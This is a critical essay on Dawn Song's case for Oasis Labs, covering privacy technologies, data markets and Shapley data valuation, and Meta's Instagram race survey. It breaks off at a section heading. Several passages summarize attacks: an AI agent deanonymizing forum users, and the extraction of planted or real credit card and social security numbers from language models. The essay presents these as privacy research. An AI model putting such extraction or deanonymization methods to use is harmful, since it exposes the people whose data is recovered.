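# Dawn Song's public case for Oasis Labs and privacy-preserving AI

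## Dawn Song, Oasis Labs and the technology she promoted

Dawn Song is a computer security researcher who has been a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, since 2007. In 2018 she co-founded Oasis Labs, a company that set out to let people use sensitive data without exposing it. She had become a MacArthur Fellow in 2010. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Dawn Song*, a profile from that year, she looked for the pattern behind a class of security flaws instead of fixing bugs one at a time, and she showed that an attacker can use the patch for a flaw as a template for programs that exploit it. She also had some business experience. A speaker biography from USENIX, a computing association, lists two earlier security companies, Ensighta Security (which FireEye bought) and Menlo Security.

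From 2018 onward, Song argued in talks, interviews and essays for what she came to call a responsible data economy. On the SuperDataScience podcast in 2022, she gave it three principles: people should have privacy and rights over their data, they should get fair value from it, and society should get as much use out of it as possible. Privacy and wide use conflict as long as using data means handing over a copy, because nobody can take the copy back. She proposed controlled use, in which someone computes on the data under set rules without ever receiving a copy.

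### The 2018 launch

On July 9, 2018, Oasis Labs (2018) announced that it had raised $45 million for a "privacy-first" cloud computing platform built on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can alter it. The backers included a16zcrypto (the cryptocurrency fund of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz), Accel and Binance. Song was chief executive, and her co-founders were Raymond Cheng, Noah Johnson and Bobby Jaros, according to the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki's entry *Dawn Song*. Converge Digest's *Oasis Labs plans cloud platform based on blockchain* (2018) repeated a report that the money came from a private token sale. If so, the investors were buying digital coins for a network that did not yet exist, and anything Song said in favor of the technology could also affect the value of those coins.

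In Data Center Knowledge's *Startup Oasis Labs Raises $45M for Cloud Platform on Blockchain Architecture*, Song said that users were losing control of their data, yet much of it was locked away where no one could benefit from it. She gave the example of medical researchers, who struggle to get the patient records they need to train models. Her proposed remedy was a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and carries out its terms automatically. Patients would put encrypted records into the contract, which would train a model on them and allow no other use. According to the article, doctors were already testing this, but it ended with doubts about whether doctors and patients would adopt it.

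A month later, in *Towards secure, practical confidential computing with open source secure enclave*, the slides for a Microsoft Research summit, Song (2018) added payment to the proposal. Under it, patients photograph their medical data, an app stores it on Oasis, researchers pay to train a model, and the payment goes to the doctors and patients. She also contrasted the online services of the day, which maximize revenue, with a future virtual assistant that the user controls.

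The press was friendly and mostly took the company's word. Within days, the investor Arrington (2018), in *Say Hello To Oasis Labs*, could point to stories in TechCrunch, the Wall Street Journal, Forbes and VentureBeat. The opening of VentureBeat's *Oasis Labs raises $45 million for privacy-first cloud on blockchain* describes the platform in almost the same words as the company's release. SiliconANGLE's *Blockchain startup Oasis Labs raises $45M for ‘privacy-first’ cloud* (2018) was slightly more thorough. Its reporter noted that the company had given few details of how the platform would work, and looked for them in an academic paper that Song had written with Cheng, Johnson and others about a system called Ekiden.

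*Ekiden* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reported 600 times the throughput of Ethereum, the leading smart-contract blockchain, at a thousandth of the cost. But Ethereum was a very slow system to compare against. The paper estimated that adding two numbers a million times on Ethereum cost $26.55 in August 2017, roughly a hundred million times the price on Amazon's cloud. A company spokesperson told SiliconANGLE that Oasis meant to compete with Amazon as well as Ethereum, and the comparison with Ethereum is weak evidence that it could. In October, while the platform was still in private testing, the abstract for Song's Berkeley talk, *Oasis* (Song, 2018), called it the first smart contract platform to offer security, privacy and high scalability.

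Oasis Labs, Song's company, is separate from the Oasis Network, a public blockchain that went live in November 2020, according to We Use Coins' *What Is Oasis?*. Oasis Network's *Branding 101* explains that users of the network pay transaction fees with its token, ROSE, vote on decisions with it and earn rewards for staking it (pledging tokens to help secure the network). A non-profit foundation coordinates the people who build on the network. In Oasis Network's *The Genesis of the Oasis Foundation*, the foundation describes itself as independent of Oasis Labs, which it calls one of the earliest technical contributors. The Oasis Protocol Foundation (2025) called itself the blockchain's steward in a press release. Success for Song's company would therefore not prove that anyone used the network, or vice versa.

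### Why deleting names is not enough

Removing names from a dataset before sharing it is simpler than using these technologies, but it fails to protect privacy because the remaining data is often as distinctive as a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the classic results. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched "anonymous" Netflix ratings to public film-review profiles using only a handful of preferences. In mobile phone records, four pairs of locations and times are enough to single out 95% of people.

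Those attacks needed structured tables or a patient investigator, but Lermen and colleagues found that language models can now identify people from ordinary text. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers, and had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so the success rate would probably be lower for careful users. But the agent also identified, as far as the researchers could check by hand, 9 of 33 scientists in interview transcripts that Anthropic had redacted before release. A medical record usually contains more identifying clues than a forum history.

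### Protecting data while a program runs on it

In her 2018 slides, Song split the problem into three threats: the program that analyzes the data may be malicious, the machine it runs on may belong to someone the data's owner has no reason to trust, and the result may reveal a secret. She proposed automatically rewriting and verifying the code to address the first threat. For the second, she listed three tools, which differ mainly in speed and in whom the user has to trust.

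A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor meant to keep data hidden from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts any data that leaves the chip for ordinary memory, using a key that only the processor holds. In a process called remote attestation, the chip also signs a statement of which program it is running, using a private key held only by the hardware. A patient's app can check that signature before it sends anything. The program runs at close to normal speed, but the user must trust the chip's design and its maker, which in Ekiden's case was Intel, the company that vouches for the signing keys. The operator can still switch the enclave off. An attacker can also use side channels, such as timing or memory use, to work out what is going on inside, and Cheng and colleagues already assumed that some enclaves would leak this way. Song noted in her slides that no commercial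 enclave design was open to public inspection. She was working with colleagues at Berkeley and MIT on an open-source one, Keystone.

Homomorphic encryption, unlike ordinary encryption, allows computation on data while it stays encrypted, so privacy doesn't depend on trusting the hardware. If E(x) and E(y) are the encrypted forms of two numbers, an additively homomorphic scheme lets anyone who holds both compute E(x + y) without learning x or y. A scheme that also handles multiplication is fully homomorphic, and additions and multiplications are enough to perform any calculation. A hospital could send encrypted scans to a cloud company, the company could run its diagnostic model on them, and only the hospital could decrypt the diagnosis.

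On SuperDataScience, Song said that under this model the user need not trust anyone, since the server sees only ciphertext. She is right about secrecy, provided the user holds the key, but encryption alone does not prove that the server ran the program it was supposed to run. The larger obstacle is speed. Song's 2018 slides put the slowdown at a factor of a million, which would stretch one second of work to eleven and a half days. They also cited a system that took 579 seconds to classify an encrypted image of a handwritten digit, though it could process many images at once. In 2022 she still called the method very expensive for large amounts of data.

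Secure multiparty computation splits a computation among several parties, none of whom sees the others' inputs. The usual method is secret sharing. Suppose a patient's record holds the value 1, for "has the disease". Her phone draws a random number between 0 and 99, say 37, and sends it to server A. It sends 64 to server B, because 37 + 64 = 101, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100. Server A learns nothing from the 37, because if the patient's value had been 0, the phone could equally have drawn 37 and sent 63 to server B.

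A second patient, who also has the disease, splits her 1 into 80 and 21. Server A adds its shares, 37 + 80 = 117, and keeps 17. Server B gets 64 + 21 = 85. The servers publish only these totals, and 17 + 85 = 102, which is 2 modulo 100, so two patients have the disease. The user has to trust that A and B will not pool their shares or, with more servers, that an attacker controls at most some fixed number of them. Addition is easy, but multiplying shared values generally requires the servers to exchange messages, and long calculations take many rounds. In 2022, Song still considered this approach more efficient than fully homomorphic encryption in some settings.

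### Limiting what the answer gives away

The result of a calculation can reveal private information even when the calculation itself is perfectly protected. If a hospital publishes an exact count of its diabetic patients on Monday and again on Tuesday, and only one person joined in between, anyone who knows who joined can infer that person's diagnosis. Machine-learning models can also leak their training data. Song described an experiment in which her group trained a language model on the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt company's correspondence, and then extracted social security and credit card numbers just by querying the model.

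Differential privacy is the standard defense. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a revision of a 2006 paper, define it like this. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person, and let M be a randomized procedure that produces an answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

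and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Any given answer is then almost equally likely whether or not a particular person took part, as long as ε is small.

Adding or removing one person changes the patient count by at most 1, so it is enough to add random noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak at zero, falling off evenly on both sides) with scale 1/ε. If the hospital picks ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. With 120 diabetic patients, the published figure might be 118 or 123, and it lands within 6 of the truth about 95% of the time. No answer is more than about 1.65 times (e^0.5) as likely with any one patient in the data as without her. The noise does not grow with the size of the hospital, so large counts stay useful. For a group of three patients, the answer is nearly useless, and NIST's *Counting Queries*, a guide from the US standards agency,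 explains that this is intended.

The guarantee weakens with each query, because someone who repeats a question enough times can average the noise away. Dwork and colleagues prove that the ε values add up. Ten such counts have a total ε of 5, and e^5 is about 148, which makes the guarantee weak. So the data holder has to set a privacy budget and stop answering once analysts have used it up. There is no formula for the right budget. NIST finalized guidelines in 2025 for judging vendors' claims, and Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, said that whoever applies the method has to settle the balance between privacy and usefulness each time. The definition also doesn't stop anyone from learning facts about groups. If a study finds that smokers get lung disease, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker who never took part.

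Patients in this example must trust the hospital, which sees every raw record. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* warns that differential privacy gives no protection if someone hacks the server, because it covers only the output. Each patient could instead randomize her own answer before sending it, so that she need not trust the hospital, but this makes the count much less accurate. For 10,000 patients at ε = 0.5, its standard deviation rises from 2.8 to nearly 200, calculated with the formulas Dwork and colleagues give. NIST considers it more promising to compute the noisy answer inside secure computation, which is as accurate as having the hospital add the noise and needs no trusted record-keeper, but is usually much slower. Song also treated these tools as parts to combine.

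### Raw data on the device, rules on the ledger

In federated learning, a server sends the model to users' devices instead of collecting their data and training the model centrally. Each device works out how the model should change to fit its own data and sends back only that update. The server combines the updates and repeats the process. Song presented this as a way to avoid trusting a central server with raw data. Users must still trust the server with some information, because each device calculates its update from the raw data, and the update can contain traces of that data. Protecting against this requires secure computation to hide the individual updates, or differential privacy to add noise to them.

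None of these tools records who used the data and for what, and Song proposed using the distributed ledger for this. In Ekiden, the ledger stores the contract's code, its data only in encrypted form, and the signatures that prove each run. A user encrypts her input and sends it to a computer with an enclave. The enclave fetches the decryption keys from a committee of other enclaves, runs the contract, and produces a result, a new encrypted state and a signature. The computers that maintain the ledger check the signature and add the new state without rerunning the contract, which accounts for most of Ekiden's speed advantage over Ethereum.

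The ledger also fixes a weakness of enclaves. An enclave has no reliable memory of its own, so a dishonest operator could restart it from an old saved state in which the privacy budget was unspent, and keep asking questions until the noise averaged out. Ekiden blocks this by releasing an answer only after the ledger has accepted the updated state. The user has to trust that enough of the ledger's computers are honest. She also has to trust the contract, because Ekiden cannot stop it from leaking secrets through a bug or by design, as Cheng and colleagues state. The ledger logs only the uses that pass through it, so it will not show that a clinic has already emailed the same record to somebody else.

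## Data as property: talks and interviews from 2019 to early 2020

Controlled use lets a researcher compute on a medical record without keeping a copy, but it doesn't determine who sets the rules or who gets the money. In 2019, Song proposed data property rights as the answer. She argued that the people and businesses that data comes from should own it, much as they own land and goods, and should be able to enforce that ownership.

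She had already made part of this case in January, at the EmTech China conference in Beijing. In TechNode's *2019 is the year of blockchain boosted privacy* (2019), she said that privacy concerns had also prevented a secure, well-regulated market for valuable data. Financial companies, for example, each hold customer records that could help train a fraud detector, but often cannot share them. An ordinary sale does not solve this problem. Even if the buyer signs an agreement, Song said, "there's no technical way to enforce how the buyer actually uses the data" once it has a copy.

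At the WIRED25 conference on November 8, Song said that businesses suffer from data breaches, the cost of complying with privacy law, and lack of access to much useful data, while individuals lose control of their data and get little in return. She argued that enforceable property rights combined with controlled use would fix both sets of problems.

The two halves of this remedy, property rights and controlled use, depend on each other. A patient can hardly enforce a right to her record against a company that keeps a copy on its own servers, because she cannot see what happens there. With controlled use but no property right, the copy would stop spreading, but the company could still set the rules for using it. One of Song's 2018 slides carried the slogan "Data is the New Oil", but data is more awkward to own than oil because several parties can hold the same data at once. A hospital, an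 insurer and a pharmacy can all have the same prescription, and selling it to a fourth party takes it away from none of them. Controlled use would reduce this difference a little by stopping copies from spreading.

Song described broader hopes for 2020 in *Taking Responsibility for Data*, an essay for the AI newsletter The Batch. She listed precise locations, prescriptions, gene sequences and motor-vehicle registrations among the data that others share and sell, and warned that this trade sometimes endangers national security as well as privacy. She wanted new regulations and business models as well as new technology. She thought the harder technical problems were in machine learning, such as making differential privacy practical for large, mixed datasets. The essay doesn't mention paying users. It counts both individuals and businesses as "data owners" but doesn't resolve cases where both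 could claim ownership, such as a hospital and the patient whose eye it scanned.

Payment was much more prominent in her interviews. In October, the podcast Eye on AI (2019) introduced her vision as one in which people control their data and corporations compensate them for using it. In a New York Times interview summarized by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she said that companies treat users' data as a product and make money from it. She said the world could be very different if users were to keep control of the data and "get revenue from it."

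### Kara and the Stanford trial

Song's group had already built a prototype of such a market. *A Demonstration of Sterling* (Hynes, Dao and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which a patient and a researcher each write a smart contract. The patient uploads her encrypted record to ordinary cloud storage and gives her contract the decryption key and her terms, such as a price or a minimum level of privacy. The researcher's contract contains the program he wants to run. When it requests the data, the patient's contract automatically checks that the program meets her terms before releasing the key. The program runs inside a secure enclave, and the patient gets paid.

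The terms could be detailed. A patient could let any contract with a particular hospital's digital signature use her record for free, and charge everyone else. She could also set a privacy budget, which her contract would track automatically.

Buyers in this market cannot inspect the data because the system keeps it private, so a dishonest seller could upload random noise or plausible fakes. Hynes and colleagues therefore called it essential for the buyer's contract to appraise the data automatically, and they expected rational buyers to refuse data they could not verify. For the demonstration, which involved no real patients, the team split a public collection of eye photographs among simulated sellers. Conference attendees played the medical researchers and trained models to detect diabetic eye disease.

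Sterling became the backend of Kara, a "data cloud" for medical records, according to DS3Lab's *Kara*, an undated primer from a research group at ETH Zurich. Kara's trial with Stanford doctors began in May 2019. Patients who volunteered used an app to submit eye-test results and health records, Knight reports in *How AI could save lives without spilling medical secrets*, an MIT Technology Review article. Oasis Labs used the data to train a model to spot signs of eye disease. It kept the records on a secure chip it had designed with other Berkeley researchers. Outsiders could run algorithms on the data and receive the results, but the data stayed in the Oasis cloud. A smart contract logged each use and checked that the computation had run correctly. DS3Lab adds that Kara trained all its models with differential privacy.

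Neither Stanford nor Oasis Labs appears to have published patient numbers, accuracy figures, payment records or any other results from the trial. Hynes and colleagues had said they would deploy Sterling and formally study how useful it was in practice, but that study doesn't seem to have appeared either. The trial therefore shows that regulators would let a hospital try the system, but not that the model worked or that patients wanted to sell their data.

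### How to price a patient's record

At WIRED25, Tom Simonite of *WIRED* pressed Song on how anyone would set prices for data. Her research group had been working on the closely related problem of how to divide a payment among the people whose data earned it. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) wrote that the question came from a system they were building with one of the largest hospitals in the US. Analysts would pay to train a model on patients' records, and the system had to split the money.

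The obvious method is to ask how much worse the model would be without a given patient, but that fails when records overlap. If two patients have identical records, removing either one changes nothing, so both would get zero, even if the model needs one of them. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a patient's contribution over every group she could have joined. Let I be the set of N patients, and let U(S) be the usefulness of a model trained only on the patients in a group S, for example its accuracy on a test. Patient i's share is

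s_i = Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / [N · C(N−1, |S|)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size.

An equivalent method is to imagine the patients arriving one at a time, credit each with the improvement she brings on arrival, and average her credit over all possible orders. Suppose source A is worth 10 alone, source B is worth 20 alone, and the two are worth 24 together because they partly overlap.

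| Order of arrival | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 14 |
| B, then A | 4 | 20 |
| Average | 7 | 17 |

So A gets 7 and B gets 17, which add up to 24.

Jia and colleagues chose this rule because it is the only one that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the whole, sources that contribute equally get equal shares, a source that never adds anything gets nothing, and when the same data serves two purposes, its share of the combined total is the sum of its shares in each. The rule divides a sum of money but doesn't determine how large the sum should be. In Sterling, that depended on the prices sellers asked and buyers accepted.

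The calculation requires a lot of computing. Thirty patients can form more than a billion possible groups, and measuring how useful each one is generally means training a model. The standard shortcut samples random orders of arrival, but the number of models it has to train still grows roughly with the square of the number of patients.

Jia and colleagues found a better method by borrowing from group testing, in which a laboratory pools many samples instead of testing each one. They train models on random groups of patients and use each result to learn about everyone in the group at once. From these results they estimate the differences between patients' values, then find a set of shares that fits those differences and adds up to the total. The number of models grows as N(log N)² instead of N² log N. For a million patients, ignoring constant factors, that cuts about 14 trillion trainings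 to about 190 million, which is still far too many for a large model.

Jia and colleagues also tested much faster methods that estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one record were missing. The fastest method's values correlated with the Shapley values but did not match them. They proved that this method generally cannot make the shares add up to the total and keep them consistent across several uses of the data. Sterling relied on a similar kind of approximation because repeated training on a blockchain would have cost too much. A market built this way would have lost some of the fairness that was the reason for choosing the Shapley value.

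The problem nearly disappears for nearest-neighbor models, a simple type of model that classifies a new patient by looking up the most similar patients on file. Such a model doesn't need retraining when a record is removed. In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019), Jia, Song and others worked out how to value data for these models. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, called the computation "surprisingly simple and efficient" but replaced its measure of usefulness with one that was better at finding mislabeled data on most of the datasets they tried.

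Five years after the first paper, Song and three colleagues made the method fast enough for a language model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) describes how to calculate each text's value while the model trains. Training consists of many small adjustments, and each text in a batch contributes to one. If a text's contribution also reduces the model's error on a chosen set of test texts, the text gains credit, and otherwise it loses some. Its total credit over all the steps is its value for that particular model. The simplest version takes hardly longer than ordinary training, but within each step it ignores overlap between texts, which mattered in the example with A and B. A version that accounts for overlap takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

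Wang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, a modest language model even then, and found that about 16% of the texts in a supposedly clean dataset had negative value. Removing those texts let a new model reach the same error with about 25% fewer training steps. In another test, they had GPT-4 write a story about a violinist that was similar in topic to a Wikipedia passage about a musician but shared almost no wording with it. The passage still ranked around 142nd by contribution among some 320,000 training texts. They concluded that data owners deserve compensation even when a model does not copy their text. The ranking supports a claim about influence, but no such measurement can settle the legal and moral question of whether influence should earn payment.

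A more basic problem is the choice of U. Wang and colleagues say the Shapley value's unique properties remove the ambiguity about which method to use, but this holds only once everyone agrees on how to measure usefulness. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue that small, reasonable changes to the measure can shift the values a great deal. If a different accuracy test rates B alone at 12 instead of 20, with the other figures unchanged, A's share rises from 7 to 11 and B's falls from 17 to 13. Diehl and Wilson also found ways that take little effort to exploit this freedom and move value from some contributors to others, so a buyer who picks the test would have some say over who gets paid.

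### Objections to owning data

Even a perfect price would not give people control over what others can learn about them. A woman who sells her genome also reveals a lot about her brother, who has not agreed to the sale. Kasy, in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance*, describes these effects, called data externalities, as ubiquitous in machine learning. They are why the case for individual privacy protection differs from the case for governing data collectively. They also weaken each seller's bargaining position. In the example above, A's data is worth 10 to a buyer who has no data, but only 4 to one who already has B's. If enough similar people sell, anyone still holding out protects very little privacy by doing so and would earn very little by selling.

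Differential privacy doesn't help here, because it is designed to allow accurate conclusions about groups. Song's best reply is probably that her contracts need not belong to individuals. A family or a patients' association could set joint terms and bargain as a group, and since Sterling let sellers program almost any condition, the design doesn't rule this out. But the group would need a way to make decisions for its members, which raises Kasy's question of collective governance again. By calling for regulation in The Batch, Song at least concedes that technology alone is not enough.

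Payments may also be tiny. If a company pays $1 million to train a model on 100,000 patients' records, the average share is $10 before fees, and most patients can't expect to get much more than that. Jia and colleagues proved that when a model is stable, meaning no single record changes it much, the difference between any two people's shares shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. In that case, an equal split is nearly as fair as the Shapley value and takes almost no computation. This makes a data market easier to run, but it weakens the case that people will earn a meaningful income from their data.

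There are two decent replies. Hynes and colleagues suggested charging for each prediction and paying the people whose records influenced it most, so a patient with a rare disease might earn money repeatedly. Song's case also never depended only on income. A patient might accept $10, or nothing, if she knew that her record would help train a diagnostic model and could not end up with an advertiser. I find this reply much stronger, but it is an argument for controlled use and hardly depends on treating data as property.

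The third worry is that people can sign away whatever they can sell. In November 2019 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang proposed guaranteed protections for Americans' data, along with compensation for anyone who chose to waive them. Malwarebytes' *'Data as property' promises fix for privacy problems, but could deepen inequality* (2019) gives the main concern in its title, since people who need the money have the most reason to accept. Song's own research strengthens this concern. Jia and colleagues added noise to half of a set of training images, as one might to protect privacy, and found that noisier images were worth less. Sterling also allowed sellers to charge in proportion to the privacy they gave up. In such a market, a poorer patient earns more by accepting weaker protection.

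Controlled use softens this. A patient who sells one use of her record does not hand over the record itself, and the privacy budget caps how much she can sell. But Sterling's contracts were irrevocable by design, which protects buyers but also holds a patient to terms she regrets unless she included an expiry date. A company could also demand terms that favor it as a condition of service, much as companies do now with privacy policies. The legal article *Beyond Data Ownership* rejects the idea that property gives people control over personal information. It proposes stricter limits on the purposes for which companies use data, and a right to sue over privacy harm even when the company followed data protection law. Both protections would still apply after someone had agreed to a company's terms.

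### The questions reporters asked

Simonite was among the few journalists to press Song on the weak points of her case. Besides prices, he raised blockchain's poor reputation and the data that people have already given away. Data already given away is an especially hard problem for her, because she had said that no technology can control a copy once a buyer has it. Her system could protect a future medical scan, but only the law could control copies of scans already shared. WIRED's article was less careful about the technology and described differential privacy as one of several "cryptographic techniques", although it works by adding noise and does not encrypt anything.

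Other coverage was less critical. Knight wrote that Oasis Labs' technology "guarantees that the information cannot be leaked or misused", a guarantee no secure enclave can provide. His article included an outside expert, David Evans of the University of Virginia, who reproduced his remark from it in a post with the same title, *How AI could save lives without spilling medical secrets*. The remark praises the general idea of computing on secret data but does not assess Oasis Labs' version. TechNode quoted only Song and two other speakers from blockchain organizations, and did not comment on her forecast that 2019 would bring more comprehensive privacy regulation.

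The Times interview got the widest coverage. IAPP and other trade and legal sites repeated Song's line about turning the data business around, mostly without new reporting. In *Data Control of the People, by the People, for the People…*, the lawyer Kardell (2019) welcomed Oasis Labs as a market solution at a time when federal privacy legislation had stalled, and argued that people with a financial stake in their data would be more attentive to the terms. Kardell presented the platform as an alternative to regulation, although Song was asking for both.

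## From paying users to selling privacy tools, mid-2020 to 2022

Through 2020, Song continued to talk about users earning from their data, especially to cryptocurrency audiences. CryptoSlate's *Why Oasis Labs’ Dawn Song is big on privacy, quantum-resistant blockchains* (2020) summarizes an October interview in which the host asked her about "DeFi 2.0". DeFi, or decentralized finance, is lending and trading through smart contracts instead of banks. In the proposed DeFi 2.0, people would earn returns on data they shared. Song replied that data about users would keep accumulating, so it was important to help them benefit from it.

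The same month, she appeared on a podcast from Orchid, a company that sells a VPN. According to Orchid's *Oasis Labs CEO Dawn Song on Building the Responsible Data Economy* (2020), she repeated her points about compliance costs and locked-away data, and added that anyone who uses data should act as a "steward" and use it to benefit people. Unlike a buyer, who only has to pay, a steward has continuing duties to the people the data describes, so this was already a step away from a simple market. The summary of *AI and the Responsible Data Economy with Dawn Song*, her interview on TWIML AI's machine-learning podcast, mentions more control for consumers and better use of data for businesses, but not payment.

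In June 2021, Song presented her whole argument to software developers at the Ray Summit in *Towards Building a Responsible Data Economy* (2021). Her *Research talk* (2021) at Microsoft's research summit has nearly the same abstract. At the Ray Summit, the first of her three principles was enforceable data rights, which she called the foundation of a data economy. SuperDataScience interviewed her on stage at ODSC West, a data-science conference, in 2022. By then her first principle had become privacy together with data rights, though she still considered the rights more important.

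By 2021 she was less sure that data could work like other property. She warned the developers that data differs from physical goods because it can be copied and shared and has externalities. In her slides she still called property rights a cornerstone of the modern economy, but she listed the question of what data rights are and who controls them as an open challenge. She offered several alternatives to individual ownership, including Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's proposal that people form unions to bargain over their data, a minimum wage for useful data, and government-regulated public data banks.

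She was also frank about how slow secure computation was. Classifying one photograph with a standard image model took about 550 seconds under two-party secure computation, roughly 180,000 times slower than the 3 milliseconds it took on a graphics processor. Training another well-known image model under a three-party version would have taken more than seven years. By contrast, Keystone, the open-source secure enclave she worked on, added less than 0.6% to processor time on standard benchmarks. Unsurprisingly, her example of a product on the Oasis platform used enclaves. It was a test version of a service that let customers of the DNA-sequencing company Nebula Genomics control how others used their genomes.

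In 2021, Song predicted that within ten years most computation would run in secure enclaves. Over the same period, she expected data trusts, which manage data on behalf of many people, to become one of the main ways of using data from different sources and to create far more value than the existing data marketplace.

### Models that memorize private data

Song's main machine-learning argument was that a model can memorize private records and later reveal them. That risk gives a company a reason to buy privacy tools even if it doesn't want to pay users. Her evidence came from two studies she co-wrote.

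Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added one sentence containing a made-up social security number to a set of financial news articles and trained a small language model on it. When they typed the sentence up to the first few digits of the number, the model completed the number. The model was much smaller than its training data, so it could not have stored all of it.

To measure this kind of memorization, they ranked the planted number against every other number that could have filled the same gap, from most to least likely according to the model. They defined a measure called exposure:

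exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank).

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is about 30, and an attacker who searches for the number the model rates most likely will find it. If it ranks in the middle, its exposure is 1, and the model gives the attacker almost no help.

They then tried real secrets, using the Enron emails to train a separate model for each employee who had sent a social security or credit card number. The attack built up candidate numbers one character at a time, always extending the most likely one so far. It recovered three of the ten secrets (two credit card numbers and one social security number) within a few hours. Trying every possible credit card number would have taken about 4,100 years on one ordinary graphics processor. The attacker needed the probabilities the model assigned to each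 character, which many services don't reveal, but did not need to see inside the model. Song gave the three-in-ten figure in her 2021 slides but left it out at ODSC West.

Standard techniques against overfitting did not stop the memorization, but training with differential privacy did. Carlini and colleagues reported that the best private model had only about 10% more error than the ordinary one. The attack failed against that model, but its ε was a billion, which is too high to give a meaningful mathematical guarantee. With ε at 1.21, the error was 36% higher than without privacy. Training was also 10 to 100 times slower. A company could therefore block this attack with a fairly small loss of accuracy, but real protection against future attacks required a much larger one.

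The second study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The team generated 200,000 passages with each of three methods, then picked 1,800 that were suspiciously easy for GPT-2 to predict, for example much easier than for a smaller model. OpenAI's researchers checked these against the training data, and 604 were memorized. Of those, 46 named individuals outside the news and 16 contained private people's contact details.

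The team chose the passages most likely to be memorized, so the result does not mean that a third of GPT-2's output was copied. They also collected whatever memorized text the model produced rather than targeting a particular person. But larger models memorized more, which was worrying. In one test of web links that appeared repeatedly in a single training document, the largest GPT-2 produced every link that appeared at least 33 times, the medium one about half of them, and the smallest none.

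Later work extracted far more. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting over 30 million distinct memorized 50-token sequences from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model about four times the size of the largest GPT-2. A token is a word or part of one. Larger models again leaked more training data.

These results support Song's case for differential privacy much more strongly than her case for a data market, because paying the owner of a credit card would not stop a model from revealing the card number.

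### From an Instagram survey to one number

Meta had a different privacy problem. It wanted to know whether its models treated people of different races differently, but its policy was not to collect users' race directly. In *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*, Austin (2021) announced a plan for an opt-in survey using secure multiparty computation, and described the method as still under development. Meta's technical paper from the same week, *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021), describes in its abstract approaches that the company was "currently scoping and piloting", and does not report a finished system.

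Starting on July 28, 2022, Instagram showed some US users a notice that led to a one-question survey run by the polling company YouGov. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) explains how the system, which Oasis Labs helped design and build, divided the information.

| Who | What they held | What they did not have |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | The answers, each under a random identifier | The Instagram account behind each identifier |
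| Meta | The account behind each identifier, and its own models' outputs | The answers |
| Oasis Labs, Northeastern University, Texas Southern University and the University of Central Florida | Shares of the answers, and Meta's outputs in encrypted form | Any readable answer or output |

YouGov split each answer into random shares, as the patient's phone did in the first section, and sent the shares to Oasis Labs and the universities. Meta then sent these organizations a model's encrypted output for each person who had answered. They summed the outputs for a chosen group, added noise for differential privacy, and returned the encrypted total for Meta to decrypt.

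A simplified version with two share-holders shows how the tools work together. Suppose Ana belongs to the group and Ben does not. Meta's model gave Ana a score of 5 and Ben a score of 3. Ana's answer is a 1, split into 37 and 64. Ben's is a 0, split into 80 and 20. As before, only the last two digits count. The first share-holder computes 37 × 5 + 80 × 3 = 425 and keeps 25. The second computes 64 × 5 + 20 × 3 = 380 and keeps 80. Their results add up to 105, which leaves 5, the group's correct total. Homomorphic encryption lets them do this without seeing the scores, because multiplying an encrypted 5 by 37 means adding up 37 copies of it.

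The system also used zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact about a hidden number without revealing the number. Song said the proofs checked, for example, that values fell within a valid range. Without this check, Meta could give Ana a score of one million and everyone else a zero, and the total would reveal her race despite the noise. If scores can only run from 0 to 1, the noise can be large enough to hide any one person.

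Even with the cryptography, participants had to trust YouGov, which had the unsplit answers and could keep them for up to 30 days after uploading the shares. Meta knew which account belonged to each identifier, so the two companies could have linked each answer to a person by combining their records. YouGov could read individual responses, though it did not know whose they were, so Meta (2023) overstated the protection when it wrote in its progress report for the year that no party could access them.

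Song called the project very successful and the first large-scale deployment of its kind. The survey did go ahead, but neither Meta's progress report nor *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023) includes a fairness measurement from it. According to the progress report, Meta was using a different method, which estimates race from surnames and zip codes, to measure who saw housing ads and to correct imbalances. The evidence that the Oasis Labs system ran is stronger than the evidence that it changed anything on Instagram.

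The project was also very different from the market Song had promoted in 2019. Users could decline the survey, and Instagram (2022) promised not to use individual answers for advertising, but its description of the terms mentions no payment. A committee inside Meta decided which analyses to allow, whereas in Kara's design a patient's own contract would have determined this.

### PrivateSQL and the lack of deployment

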